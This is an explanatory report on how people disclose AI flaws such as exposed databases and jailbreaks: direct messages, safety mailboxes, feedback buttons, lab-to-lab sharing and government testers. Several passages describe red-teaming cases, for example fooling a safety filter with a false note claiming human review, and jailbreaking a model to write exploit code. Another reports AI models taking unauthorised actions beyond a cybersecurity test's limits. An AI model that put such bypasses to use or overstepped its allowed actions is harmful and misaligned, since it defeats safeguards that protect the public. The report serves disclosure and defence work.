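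The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same flaw independently of Wiz and spent several hours trying to contact Moltbook's founders on social media before reaching Schlicht on X, according to BeyondMachines' *AI social network Moltbook leaks all AI agent authentication keys*. O'Reilly also sent instructions for a repair, so Wiz's message may not have been the only reason for the first fix. Wiz's times start with a message to the right person, so they leave out the work of reaching that person, which took O'Reilly hours.

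The table gives the elapsed times for the three cases. The Paradox.ai and Moltbook times come from the researchers' logs, and the DeepSeek time comes from press reports.

| Company and route | Event | Time since first contact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: emails and LinkedIn messages to everyone Wiz could find | Database closed | About 30 minutes, under an hour in all accounts |
| Paradox.ai: emails to staff, and a report to McDonald's | McDonald's replies | 38 min |
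| | Test account's password disabled | 1 h 45 min |
| | Paradox.ai confirms both fixes | 28 h 32 min |
| Moltbook: direct message on X | First tables secured | 1 h 41 min |
| | More tables secured | 2 h 25 min |
| | Outsiders can no longer change posts | 2 h 56 min |
| | Last tables secured | 3 h 12 min |

Three well-publicised successes are weak evidence of how fast such messages usually work. All three also involved ordinary security holes, which one competent person could confirm within minutes and close by changing a setting, a password or a few lines of code. A jailbreak reported to a founder may have no such quick fix.

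### Going to the hosting company

Moltbook's mistake is common in apps built with AI assistants. UpGuard, a security company, looked for it across about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase and found 16,326 databases that outsiders could read. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, a Russian news article on the research, that more than half appeared to hold personal information. UpGuard examined only a few databases closely and notified the owners of apps where it confirmed a serious exposure, so thousands of other owners may never have heard from anyone.

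A host can reach all of them, or make the mistake harder to make. Supabase now turns on access rules by default for tables that developers create through its control panel, and warns owners about unprotected ones. At the end of May 2026, it also began changing new projects so that their tables don't open automatically to outside requests. These changes started before the UpGuard findings became news. Existing tables, however, keep their old permissions until the owner checks them.

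In November 2026 researchers found a similar problem in apps that people had built with Grok, Elon Musk's AI system. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that anyone could open 35,578 of these apps without signing in, and that they exposed internal data from more than 30 organisations. The apps then went offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026). This suggests that the platform took them down, since thousands of separate owners are unlikely to have done so together.

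A hosting company is less useful when only one customer has made a mistake. Disclose.io says a company running a shared platform has no authority over each customer's security, so Disclose.io's tool now lists the host separately from the owner. The host may still forward a message, and it may be the only party that knows whom to contact about an anonymous app.

### When the published address fails

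Researchers sometimes need a personal route even when a company does publish an address. On 15 December 2025 the AI security company Mindgard found a flaw in Cursor, the AI code editor. On Windows, opening a project that an attacker had prepared could run the attacker's program without warning. Mindgard wrote to the address in Cursor's security.txt file that day and again three days later, but got no answer.

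After a month of trying Cursor's official email address without success, Mindgard asked on LinkedIn on 13 January whether anyone had a contact at the company. A commenter tagged Cursor's chief information security officer, who replied two days after the post. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, an automated step should have invited Mindgard to Cursor's private bounty program on HackerOne when the first email arrived, but it had failed.

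But it didn't get the flaw fixed. HackerOne closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it after reproducing the problem, and confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April, including by contacting the security officer directly, but Cursor sent none. Mindgard published the flaw on 14 July, seven months after the first email. The flaw was still present in the latest version Mindgard had tested.

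This account is Mindgard's, and Cursor may have had undisclosed reasons for the delay. Even so, the security officer had read and understood the message, which was all that the reporters in the DeepSeek and Moltbook cases had needed. The person who answers at a company of Cursor's size may have to persuade other teams to do the work, while at a very small company that person may also do the work. UpGuard notified My Jedai, a Russian chatbot business with fewer than 15 employees, of an exposed database on 1 May 2025. The company replied the next day that it had secured the data, according to UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us*.

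### Journalists as go-betweens

A finder can also give the information to a journalist, who then contacts the company. This suits people who don't want the company to know their name, and a press office may answer a reporter when it would ignore a stranger. Krebs on Security (2021) describes an example from outside AI, in which a source sent Krebs stolen login details for a large clothing retailer's private network. Krebs found no security.txt file on the retailer's website, so he guessed and sent a warning to its "security@" address. Any other finder would have had to guess too, though a well-known name may improve the odds of a reply.

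Some news outlets look for exposed data themselves. In October 2026 Cybernews, which has its own research team, reported on an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, a company that gives customers access to models from several AI vendors. The storage area contained 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, some of which included home addresses. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company, and that the researchers found no sign that anyone malicious had downloaded it. The storage ran on Microsoft's cloud, so the researchers could have contacted Microsoft if 302.ai had not responded.

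Journalists can also check a claim before the public hears it. In the Moltbook case, 404 Media confirmed that the database was open and changed O'Reilly's account on the site, with his permission, to demonstrate the danger, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*. A company finds it harder to dismiss a flaw that a reporter has confirmed. But the journalist wants a story, and the finder loses some control over when it appears and how much it reveals.

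A message from a news outlet does not guarantee a quick repair either. Cybernews found more than 300,000 files from the AI chatbot company WotNot in open storage, including passports and medical records. WotNot took over two months to close it, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online*.

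## What happens to reports sent to safety mailboxes and in-product forms?

People who report a model's bad behaviour through a safety mailbox or a feedback form often get no reply, or only an automated one. The report may still be useful, because vendors use some of this feedback to train later models. That process is slow, and it does little for someone who has found a universal jailbreak and wants the vendor to stop it now.

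Piao and colleagues found these unpaid alternative channels at eight vendors, including OpenAI, Cohere and Canva. The browser maker Brave told researchers that "AI misuse" and "issues with models" were not valid vulnerabilities. Some vendors gave no address and said only that AI issues should be "reported to the AI developer team", so the reporter has to find that team.

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also use other channels for AI flaws that their programmes exclude. OpenAI now does too, because its safety bounty accepts some AI flaws but not jailbreaks.

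### Feedback buttons

The simplest alternative channel is the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examined ChatGPT's version and included a survey of 526 users in May 2023. Clicking a thumb opened a comment box with checkboxes for common complaints. Cooper and Zafiroglu concluded that the design encouraged quick, individual comments about performance and discouraged discussion among users. Feedback went only from the user to OpenAI.

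OpenAI combined answers that users had flagged as false with other labelled examples to train reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, this helped make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

The method works for a common fault because many users flag similar answers, so it doesn't matter much if OpenAI overlooks one of them. It is less suited to a universal jailbreak, which the vendor may hear about from only one person.

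Google nevertheless asks people to report jailbreaks "via in-product feedback, and not through the VRP", its reward programme, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Kotsovinos and Flynn write that Google's safety teams use the details recorded with this feedback for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

Google has good reason to want those details. In its review of the first year of AI bounties, Google wrote that even a clear report with a screen recording was sometimes not enough to reproduce a flaw. Closely related models can respond differently, and further training can make a problem disappear and come back. When staff can't reproduce a flaw, they can't tell whether they are testing it wrongly, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour appears only about once in a hundred attempts. An emailed screenshot may not show which model version produced the answer, so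 a button that records the version removes some of this uncertainty.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the button and found it unsuitable for reporting a serious jailbreak. They could label a response "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track what happened next. They also couldn't describe the jailbreak method, because the feedback concerns a particular response. If Google records the whole conversation, an analyst might work out the method. But the analyst would first have to notice that complaint among all the others, and wouldn't know that the same text unlocks many other answers.

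Barton-Cooper and Gleave also looked at Google's form for legal complaints, where users explain why an answer is unlawful in their country. Google warns on the form that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". The form is a poor fit for jailbreaks because someone who has found one may not know whether the answer breaks a law.

A Gemini user described a similar experience in an undated post on Google's cloud forum, *Critical Security Vulnerability in Gemini Models Allowing Complete Bypass of Restrictions*. The user first reported the flaw on Google's bug bounty site. Google replied that it might be out of scope and recommended product feedback. The user sent a detailed report that way, heard nothing, and posted on the forum to ask for a direct contact on the security team. The post leaves out the details of the flaw, so readers can't judge how serious it was.

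### Web forms

A web form with a free-text box lets the reporter explain how a jailbreak works. An older version of OpenAI's security bounty rules directed reports of model issues to such a form so that OpenAI's researchers could use them to improve the model. OpenAI also said it might reward academic research on model safety in very limited cases, and gave a separate email address for submitting papers.

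OpenAI has another feedback form that invites "examples where our models did not meet your expectations". Anyone who submits it agrees that OpenAI may use the material for training and evaluation. This suggests that OpenAI treats the submissions mainly as data, which would give it less need to reply than if it were investigating a particular flaw.

In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained about the lack of replies to reports. One wrote that even a comprehensive report would probably go unanswered, and suggested that OpenAI review each report and then use a standard reply to tell the reporter if the problem was already known, already fixed or another company's responsibility, or if the report was unclear or wrong. This would take OpenAI little extra work if someone already reads every report, because that person has to make much the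 same judgement anyway.

OpenAI promises more to people who report ordinary security holes. Under its policy for assigning CVE identifiers (OpenAI, 2025), it aims to acknowledge those reports within three business days and to share noteworthy progress. It also credits reporters in published advisories if they ask. The policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, which OpenAI encourages people to report through "dedicated channels".

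Companies can also reward reports sent through forms. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it ran a contest in which people used an online form to submit free-form reports about possible risks and harms. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that winners received $500 in credits for OpenAI's services.

### Safety mailboxes

Email is the most flexible of these channels. The reporter can describe the method, attach evidence and mention which other models are affected.

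In a security.txt file valid until June 2026, the AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, asked people to report jailbreaks and prompt injections in its Grok models to its AI Safety team at safety@x.ai. It gave no further instructions for these reports. But for ordinary security holes, xAI explained how to write a good report, which address its replies would come from, and how much it would pay, from $250 to $20,000 depending on severity.

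Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety mailbox in October 2025. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful responses, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the only reply was automated. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI invites people to report safety issues and promises, "We take every report seriously."

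This is one message to one company. The automated reply shows only that the message arrived, but the silence after it doesn't prove that nobody read it. DeepSeek, for example, closed its exposed database without answering Wiz. Wiz could see that the database had been closed, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether the jailbreak later stopped working.

The redacted screenshots also show why a safety team needs to write back. Leaving out the dangerous details was sensible, since email is a poor way to send weapons instructions, but it gave xAI less evidence to judge the report on. Normally the company would ask for the missing details and arrange a secure way to send them. OpenAI, for example, accepts encrypted reports of security incidents.

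Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering reports. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". This motive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence. Ignoring a report would also give xAI little legal protection, because the automated reply is evidence that the company received it. The team may instead have been too small, or the mailbox may have been full of trivial complaints.

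Published accounts probably make safety mailboxes look worse than they are. Someone who gets a quick answer has less reason to write about it, and a vendor that adds a filter because of an email may never say so. These few cases therefore can't show how often such reports fail.

Even when someone reads a report, that person may not be able to fix the problem. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberately provocative simplification, that conventional bug reports go to software engineers and AI reports go to data scientists. They recommend that researchers find out which departments receive each kind. If this guess is right, a report of an urgent jailbreak may reach data scientists, who would usually retrain the model, when another team could block the jailbreak sooner with a filter.

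OpenAI has partly addressed this in its newer bounty. According to OpenAI, its safety and security bounty teams both sort submissions and can move a report from one programme to the other, so a reporter who picks the wrong programme doesn't necessarily have to start again.

The table compares the alternative channels with OpenAI's route for security reports.

| Channel | What the reporter can send | Response | Who reads it |
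|---|---|---|---|
| Google's thumbs-down button | A flagged answer and a label | None in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's test | Google's AI safety teams |
| Google's legal form | An answer and why it is unlawful | No guarantee of action | Unclear |
| OpenAI's feedback forms | Examples of bad answers | Often none, according to forum users | OpenAI's researchers |
| xAI's safety mailbox | Anything that fits in an email | Automated reply in Barton-Cooper's test | xAI's AI Safety team |
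| OpenAI's security reporting route | A technical security flaw | Acknowledgement within three business days, as a target | OpenAI's security team |

### Do model flaws belong in a disclosure programme?

OpenAI says it keeps these reports separate because model flaws can't be fixed directly. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google making a similar point, that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

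The argument is strongest for general tendencies, such as a chatbot's habit of flattering its users. Engineers can't remove the flattery by correcting one line of code, and the thousandth report gives the vendor another example but no new information about what is wrong. A bounty programme would still have to decide who found the flaw first and when to call it fixed.

Changing the model can also make it worse at other things. One participant in the OpenAI forum thread warned that a model trained never to give a false web link might also stop giving correct ones, and that blocking a jailbreak might make it refuse harmless role-playing games. The participant thought many such problems were a "field of research" and that OpenAI had no ready fix for them.

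Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. For instance, a vendor might train a separate filter to recognise a technique and its variations, without retraining the main model.

A filter works well against a jailbreak with a recognisable pattern, which makes a single detailed report valuable. It is less effective against techniques unlike those it has learned, because the model can still produce the harmful answer if someone gets past the filter. It doesn't help with flattery, since there is no attack to recognise. It can also block legitimate questions, so the vendor has to test it before using it widely.

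Google's experience suggests that vendors can act on many AI reports. In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to reduce the problem, a rate similar to that of its whole reward programme. But Google excluded jailbreaks from the bounties, so the rate is little guide to how many jailbreaks it could have fixed.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks in their restricted biology programmes. Anthropic says one aim of its bounty is to give people "one central legitimate channel for reporting publicly available jailbreaks". It also runs an unpaid programme, open to everyone, for cyber jailbreaks.

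These programmes show that a bounty can handle at least some jailbreaks. That doesn't mean every jailbreak has a quick fix, because a company can also learn from one it can't fully prevent. Anthropic, for example, uses its bounty to assess its safeguards and test whether its monitoring detects attacks.

OpenAI's public safety bounty allows exceptions for harmful flaws that have a specific remedy. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls this standard vague and argues that OpenAI should probably accept reports of disallowed content when the information is dangerous. It quotes OpenAI as saying that such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". That is a reason to expect a slower or less complete fix, but OpenAI would still benefit from knowing about a dangerous answer.

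*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a summary of a paper by 34 authors from fields including machine learning, security and law, warns that many researchers don't report the AI flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected companies. It calls for a standard report format and for companies to adopt bounties for AI flaws more broadly. The harms it aims to prevent include bad mental health advice and sexual images made without a person's consent, which many security programmes wouldn't cover.

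Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, divides the reports in a more practical way. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in August 2026, classes universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, along with other severe safeguard weaknesses that have a feasible technical fix. Transluce generally warns the developer of these first and, for publicly available systems, publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait longer. For most other behavioural flaws, such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case whether to give advance notice, based on whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw in time and whether keeping it private would protect the public.

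This approach is better than sending every model flaw to a feedback form because it accounts for how dangerous the flaw is and what the vendor can do about it. Someone needs to investigate a universal jailbreak and reply to the person who reported it, but a button is adequate for reporting a mildly flattering answer. Serious flaws with no quick fix are harder to handle. For example, Transluce's behavioural category also includes the sexual grooming of minors, for which a thumbs-down is not enough. Even if retraining takes months, the vendor may be able to restrict the product in the meantime.

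Vendors also have a practical reason to provide a route that researchers trust. Transluce may withhold advance notice from vendors that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, so they could learn about a dangerous flaw at the same time as the public.

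## Who gets heard through personal contacts, and how do labs warn each other?

A researcher who gets no answer from a safety mailbox may do better by messaging an acquaintance at the company, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave did, but most researchers don't know anyone there. Six AI companies have an agreement that lets them privately tell one another about jailbreaks, and government testers in the United States and Britain privately report flaws directly to the labs.

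### What FAR.AI's standing achieved

Few outside groups are better placed to be heard by labs than FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads. It tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release, and tests released models for governments. Gleave worked briefly at Google DeepMind and has many contacts at other developers. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper call FAR.AI's experience with labs uneven. Labs listen, but they dispute how serious its findings are, decide on their own when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding.

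FAR.AI still criticises labs despite this standing. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found only three partial vulnerabilities. FAR.AI still publicly objected that the product relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, which could create a single point of failure.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave blame the disputes over severity partly on incentives. Companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Outside testers have the opposite incentive, because a severe finding makes their work look more important. Labs often grade jailbreaks on unpublished scales, so an outsider can't easily show that a grade is wrong. FAR.AI's account doesn't describe any particular dispute, so readers can't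 judge who was right.

### Why a known sender gets through

A report sent to a public address joins a queue, and the first person to read it may know little about the product. A message to an acquaintance at the lab skips that queue and reaches someone who already believes the sender is competent, can find out which team runs the safeguard, and can vouch for the report to that team.

A message from an unknown sender may never reach anyone who can act on it. In *Many researchers are pseudonymous. That doesn’t justify ignoring their alerts*, Dissent (2025) recalls a US Federal Trade Commission case against Fandango, which sells cinema tickets. A researcher warned the company about a vulnerability, but its customer service system classed the message as a password reset request, sent an automated reply and marked the matter "resolved". Fandango learned of the flaw only when the commission's staff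 contacted it.

An article by Dissent, the pseudonymous owner of the news site DataBreaches.net, describes a more recent case, also from outside AI. A researcher known as JayeLTee emailed Roomster, a service for finding flatmates, three times to say that it was exposing customers' data. Dissent also messaged the chief executive on LinkedIn. Neither got a reply. Roomster's lawyer later said the company hadn't known who they were and had feared extortion. The company did respond promptly to the New York attorney general's office.

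Roomster had some reason to be cautious, since criminals send messages like these too. But JayeLTee's first email gave the address of the exposed storage and links to a few files. Dissent points out that whoever managed the storage would have recognised it and could have checked the claim safely, without knowing anything about the sender.

A jailbreak can be harder to check this way. The reporter may have redacted the dangerous details, as Barton-Cooper did for xAI, and even with the full answer, only a chemist may be able to tell whether weapons instructions would work. A reporter's reputation therefore matters more for a jailbreak than for an open database.

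Companies also have good reason to filter by trust when they receive more reports than they can read. Automated submissions have already led Google to pause part of its reward programme. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued before a congressional subcommittee that channels for information about AI risks should put "signal rather than volume" first, so that important warnings don't get lost (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Someone whose last five reports were accurate will probably send an accurate sixth, so it makes sense to read it early.

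Newcomers have no track record, but dismissing one who has found a universal jailbreak can hurt a company much more than reading a bad report. Reputation is therefore better for deciding which reports to read first than which to ignore. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) makes a related case for using both public bounties, which bring in many varied reports from a wide pool of people, and specialist teams, which can find subtler flaws that take deep technical knowledge.

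The evidence on who loses out consists mostly of individual cases like JayeLTee's. Contacts such as Gleave's come from jobs and testing contracts, which a student or self-taught researcher is unlikely to have. Nationality can matter as well. In September 2026, only selected US organisations could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Researchers elsewhere could test Fable 5.1, a more restricted version of the same model. This limits who can look for flaws, though it doesn't show that labs ignore reports from abroad.

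### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Labs can also learn about a flaw from one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out terms for this in March 2025. The six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) may exchange information about weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. The agreement is voluntary, and at first only members could take part.

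A company that receives such information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, which include improving defences against known attacks and generating training data to close a known safety gap. These limits help protect the companies' intellectual property. The members are also competitors, so they must stay within antitrust law when they exchange information. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust law and export controls allow them to share.

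The Forum has published very little about how much its members use the agreement. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged "jailbreak repositories" and other material, and that this had helped them improve their models' safety. It doesn't give the number of exchanges or describe any fixes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, had earlier judged the details of how the agreement was used "unclear". Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to use the channel heavily and to publish how often they do.

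The best example of a warning about jailbreaks predates the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies. The announcement gives no dates and doesn't make clear whether those researchers heard before the public did. Early notice matters because some attacks work on several companies' models, and once one is published, criminals can use it on all of them. A rival that hears before publication can test its own model and prepare a filter.

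In a more recent example, from April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly using the Frontier Model Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that trained their own models on the American models' answers. This account is second-hand, from a blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum* that relies on Bloomberg's reporting, but it suggests that the channel works when members share a commercial interest. It is weaker evidence of whether a lab would tell its rivals about an embarrassing vulnerability in its own model.

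### Amazon's warning to Anthropic

In June 2026 a product went offline after one Forum member privately warned another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

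On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night.

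The dispute was again about severity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

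Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions people normally ask when defending their own systems. Anthropic ran the tests and chose to consult Moussouris, but outsiders can fairly easily check whether other public models can do the same thing.

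Although Anthropic considered the flaw minor, it trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June.

Amazon had far more standing than an independent researcher, but Anthropic still disagreed with it about the danger. The government could take the product off the market, which gave Anthropic a much stronger reason to act. Officials heard about the jailbreak within two days of the launch, so nobody can know what Anthropic would have done if Amazon had kept the matter private longer.

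The episode may also make labs more guarded with one another. A month earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had warned that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Amazon found this flaw itself, not through anything Anthropic had shared. But a lab deciding whether to tell rivals about a jailbreak of its own model now has to consider who else those rivals might tell.

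### A common scale for severity

After the dispute, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The draft that Anthropic published scores a jailbreak on four points:

| What the scale measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts | Adds nothing to the tools attackers already have |
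| Breadth | Works for many kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of use in an attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think it is too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is level 0, whatever its other scores would have been.

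That last rule favours Anthropic's side of the argument over Fable 5. If other models can do everything the jailbreak unlocked, there is no capability gain and the flaw counts only as informational. The rule is sensible in principle, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that matches a free tool. But the result depends heavily on which other tools the scorer uses for comparison.

The discoverability rule gives a jailbreak a lower score if the person reporting it has kept it secret than if they have posted it online. This reflects the immediate danger, since fewer attackers know about a secret technique. But a vendor that prioritized reports by total score alone would respond less urgently to the people who had been most careful.

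Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Forum itself proposed a rating system in November. The system resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. A common scale would let FAR.AI and the labs argue about severity in the same terms. But it would not settle who scores the reports, and vendors that grade reports about their own models would still have a reason to understate their severity.

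### Government testers

Two government bodies have closer access to the labs than most outside researchers do: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both work with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, and Meserole says many leading developers have similar arrangements with the US government.

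OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. CAISI found two security holes but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website where they had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

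The work on jailbreaks took much longer. AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed the product, adjusted how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its filters.

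AISI could do this because OpenAI gave it access that ordinary researchers don't get. AISI's testers used versions of the models with some safeguards removed, read the reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations, and worked without the automatic bans that would normally stop them. Anthropic gave both institutes similar help, including the live scores that its filters assigned to each attempt. The testers found they could get past an early filter by adding a false note saying that a human had already reviewed the text.

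Anthropic fixed that flaw directly. When the testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, the company redesigned the safeguard to address the whole class of attack. The models without safeguards also let the testers measure precisely how harmful an answer was, which makes the disputes over severity that FAR.AI describes less likely.

Most of what the public knows about these exchanges comes from the companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts in September 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* referred readers to those accounts for details. The companies chose which flaws to describe and had little reason to include any they had failed to fix. AISI does publish some results of its own, such as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026),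 a study of the model's own misbehaviour that drew on pre-release tests.

An institute that tests several companies' models can also warn more than one of them about the same problem. On 3 August 2026 AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test that began on 25 July. According to Ticong, 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

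The arrangement depends on the lab's consent. A few weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, Ticong reports, citing the Financial Times. The British government said it was still working closely with Anthropic, and neither side gave a reason. AISI could still find flaws after the release, but it could no longer report them before anyone could use the model.

### When one jailbreak works on several models

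These exchanges are most valuable when the same jailbreak works on models from different companies. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reports that attacks researchers found on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also worked unchanged on the leading companies' systems.

Attackers can use this to avoid detection. By the end of AISI's work with OpenAI, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the user. Someone who develops the attack on a downloaded model sets off no alarms, because the vendor never sees the failed attempts. The first company to notice the finished attack may therefore be the only one that can warn the others in time.

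A researcher's warning to one company may not reach the others. Longpre and Appel found that people who report a flaw often tell only one developer, and some bounty NDAs leave it unclear whether they may tell another. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly lets them do so.

Sharing doesn't help much if the recipient fails to act. FAR.AI tested, under identical conditions, how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Grok's maker is outside the Forum, but Google is a founding member. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention research that broke two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that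 were already public, so the makers of those two models didn't need a private warning to learn about the techniques.

### Vendors outside the circle

Companies outside the Forum have no right to its members' warnings. As of June 2026, these companies included SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and the many smaller companies that build products on other firms' models. A member can still contact one of them directly, and a smaller company may benefit when its model supplier fixes a flaw. Otherwise, an outside company may learn about a jailbreak only when someone publishes or uses it.

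The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers. Meserole argues that building on existing relationships is faster and more effective than creating new institutions. That is probably true for companies that already have such relationships, but this approach does little to help a start-up that nobody at the Forum knows.

A rival proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would admit more companies. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia, published a draft plan for it in August 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that the exchange would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, and treat open and proprietary systems equally. No single vendor would control its findings.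 With more members, more people could leak a working jailbreak, so the exchange may have to withhold the most dangerous details from some members.

Makers of open-weight models have trouble acting on a warning even when they get one. A company that runs its own model can add a filter for every user at once. The maker of an open-weight model can add one only on its own service, so other companies that host the model need the warning too. People who run the model on their own computers can ignore updates or remove the safeguards, so for them the maker can only try to make the next version harder to jailbreak.

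## How fast are private routes, and what happens when nobody answers?

A private report can bring a fix within an hour, but when researchers have sent warnings in bulk and tracked the results, most brought no fix. The largest experiments tested the owners of websites and networks rather than AI vendors, which may do better because they employ more engineers and have more to lose. When a vendor doesn't reply, the reporter has to decide how long to wait and whether to publish.

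### Why the well-known fast cases mislead

DeepSeek, Paradox.ai and Moltbook all began closing their security holes within two hours of a stranger's message. These cases are poor evidence that writing directly to people is usually fast, because successes like these are much more likely to become public. A researcher whose message to a founder goes unanswered has less of a story, and may be unable to tell it without exposing a flaw that is still open. If fifty researchers write to fifty founders and five get a fix that night, the public will probably hear about those five. Some very bad outcomes also become public, because the researcher is angry or wants to warn users. The public is least likely to hear about an ordinary case, in which a vendor fixes the flaw after two months and nobody complains.

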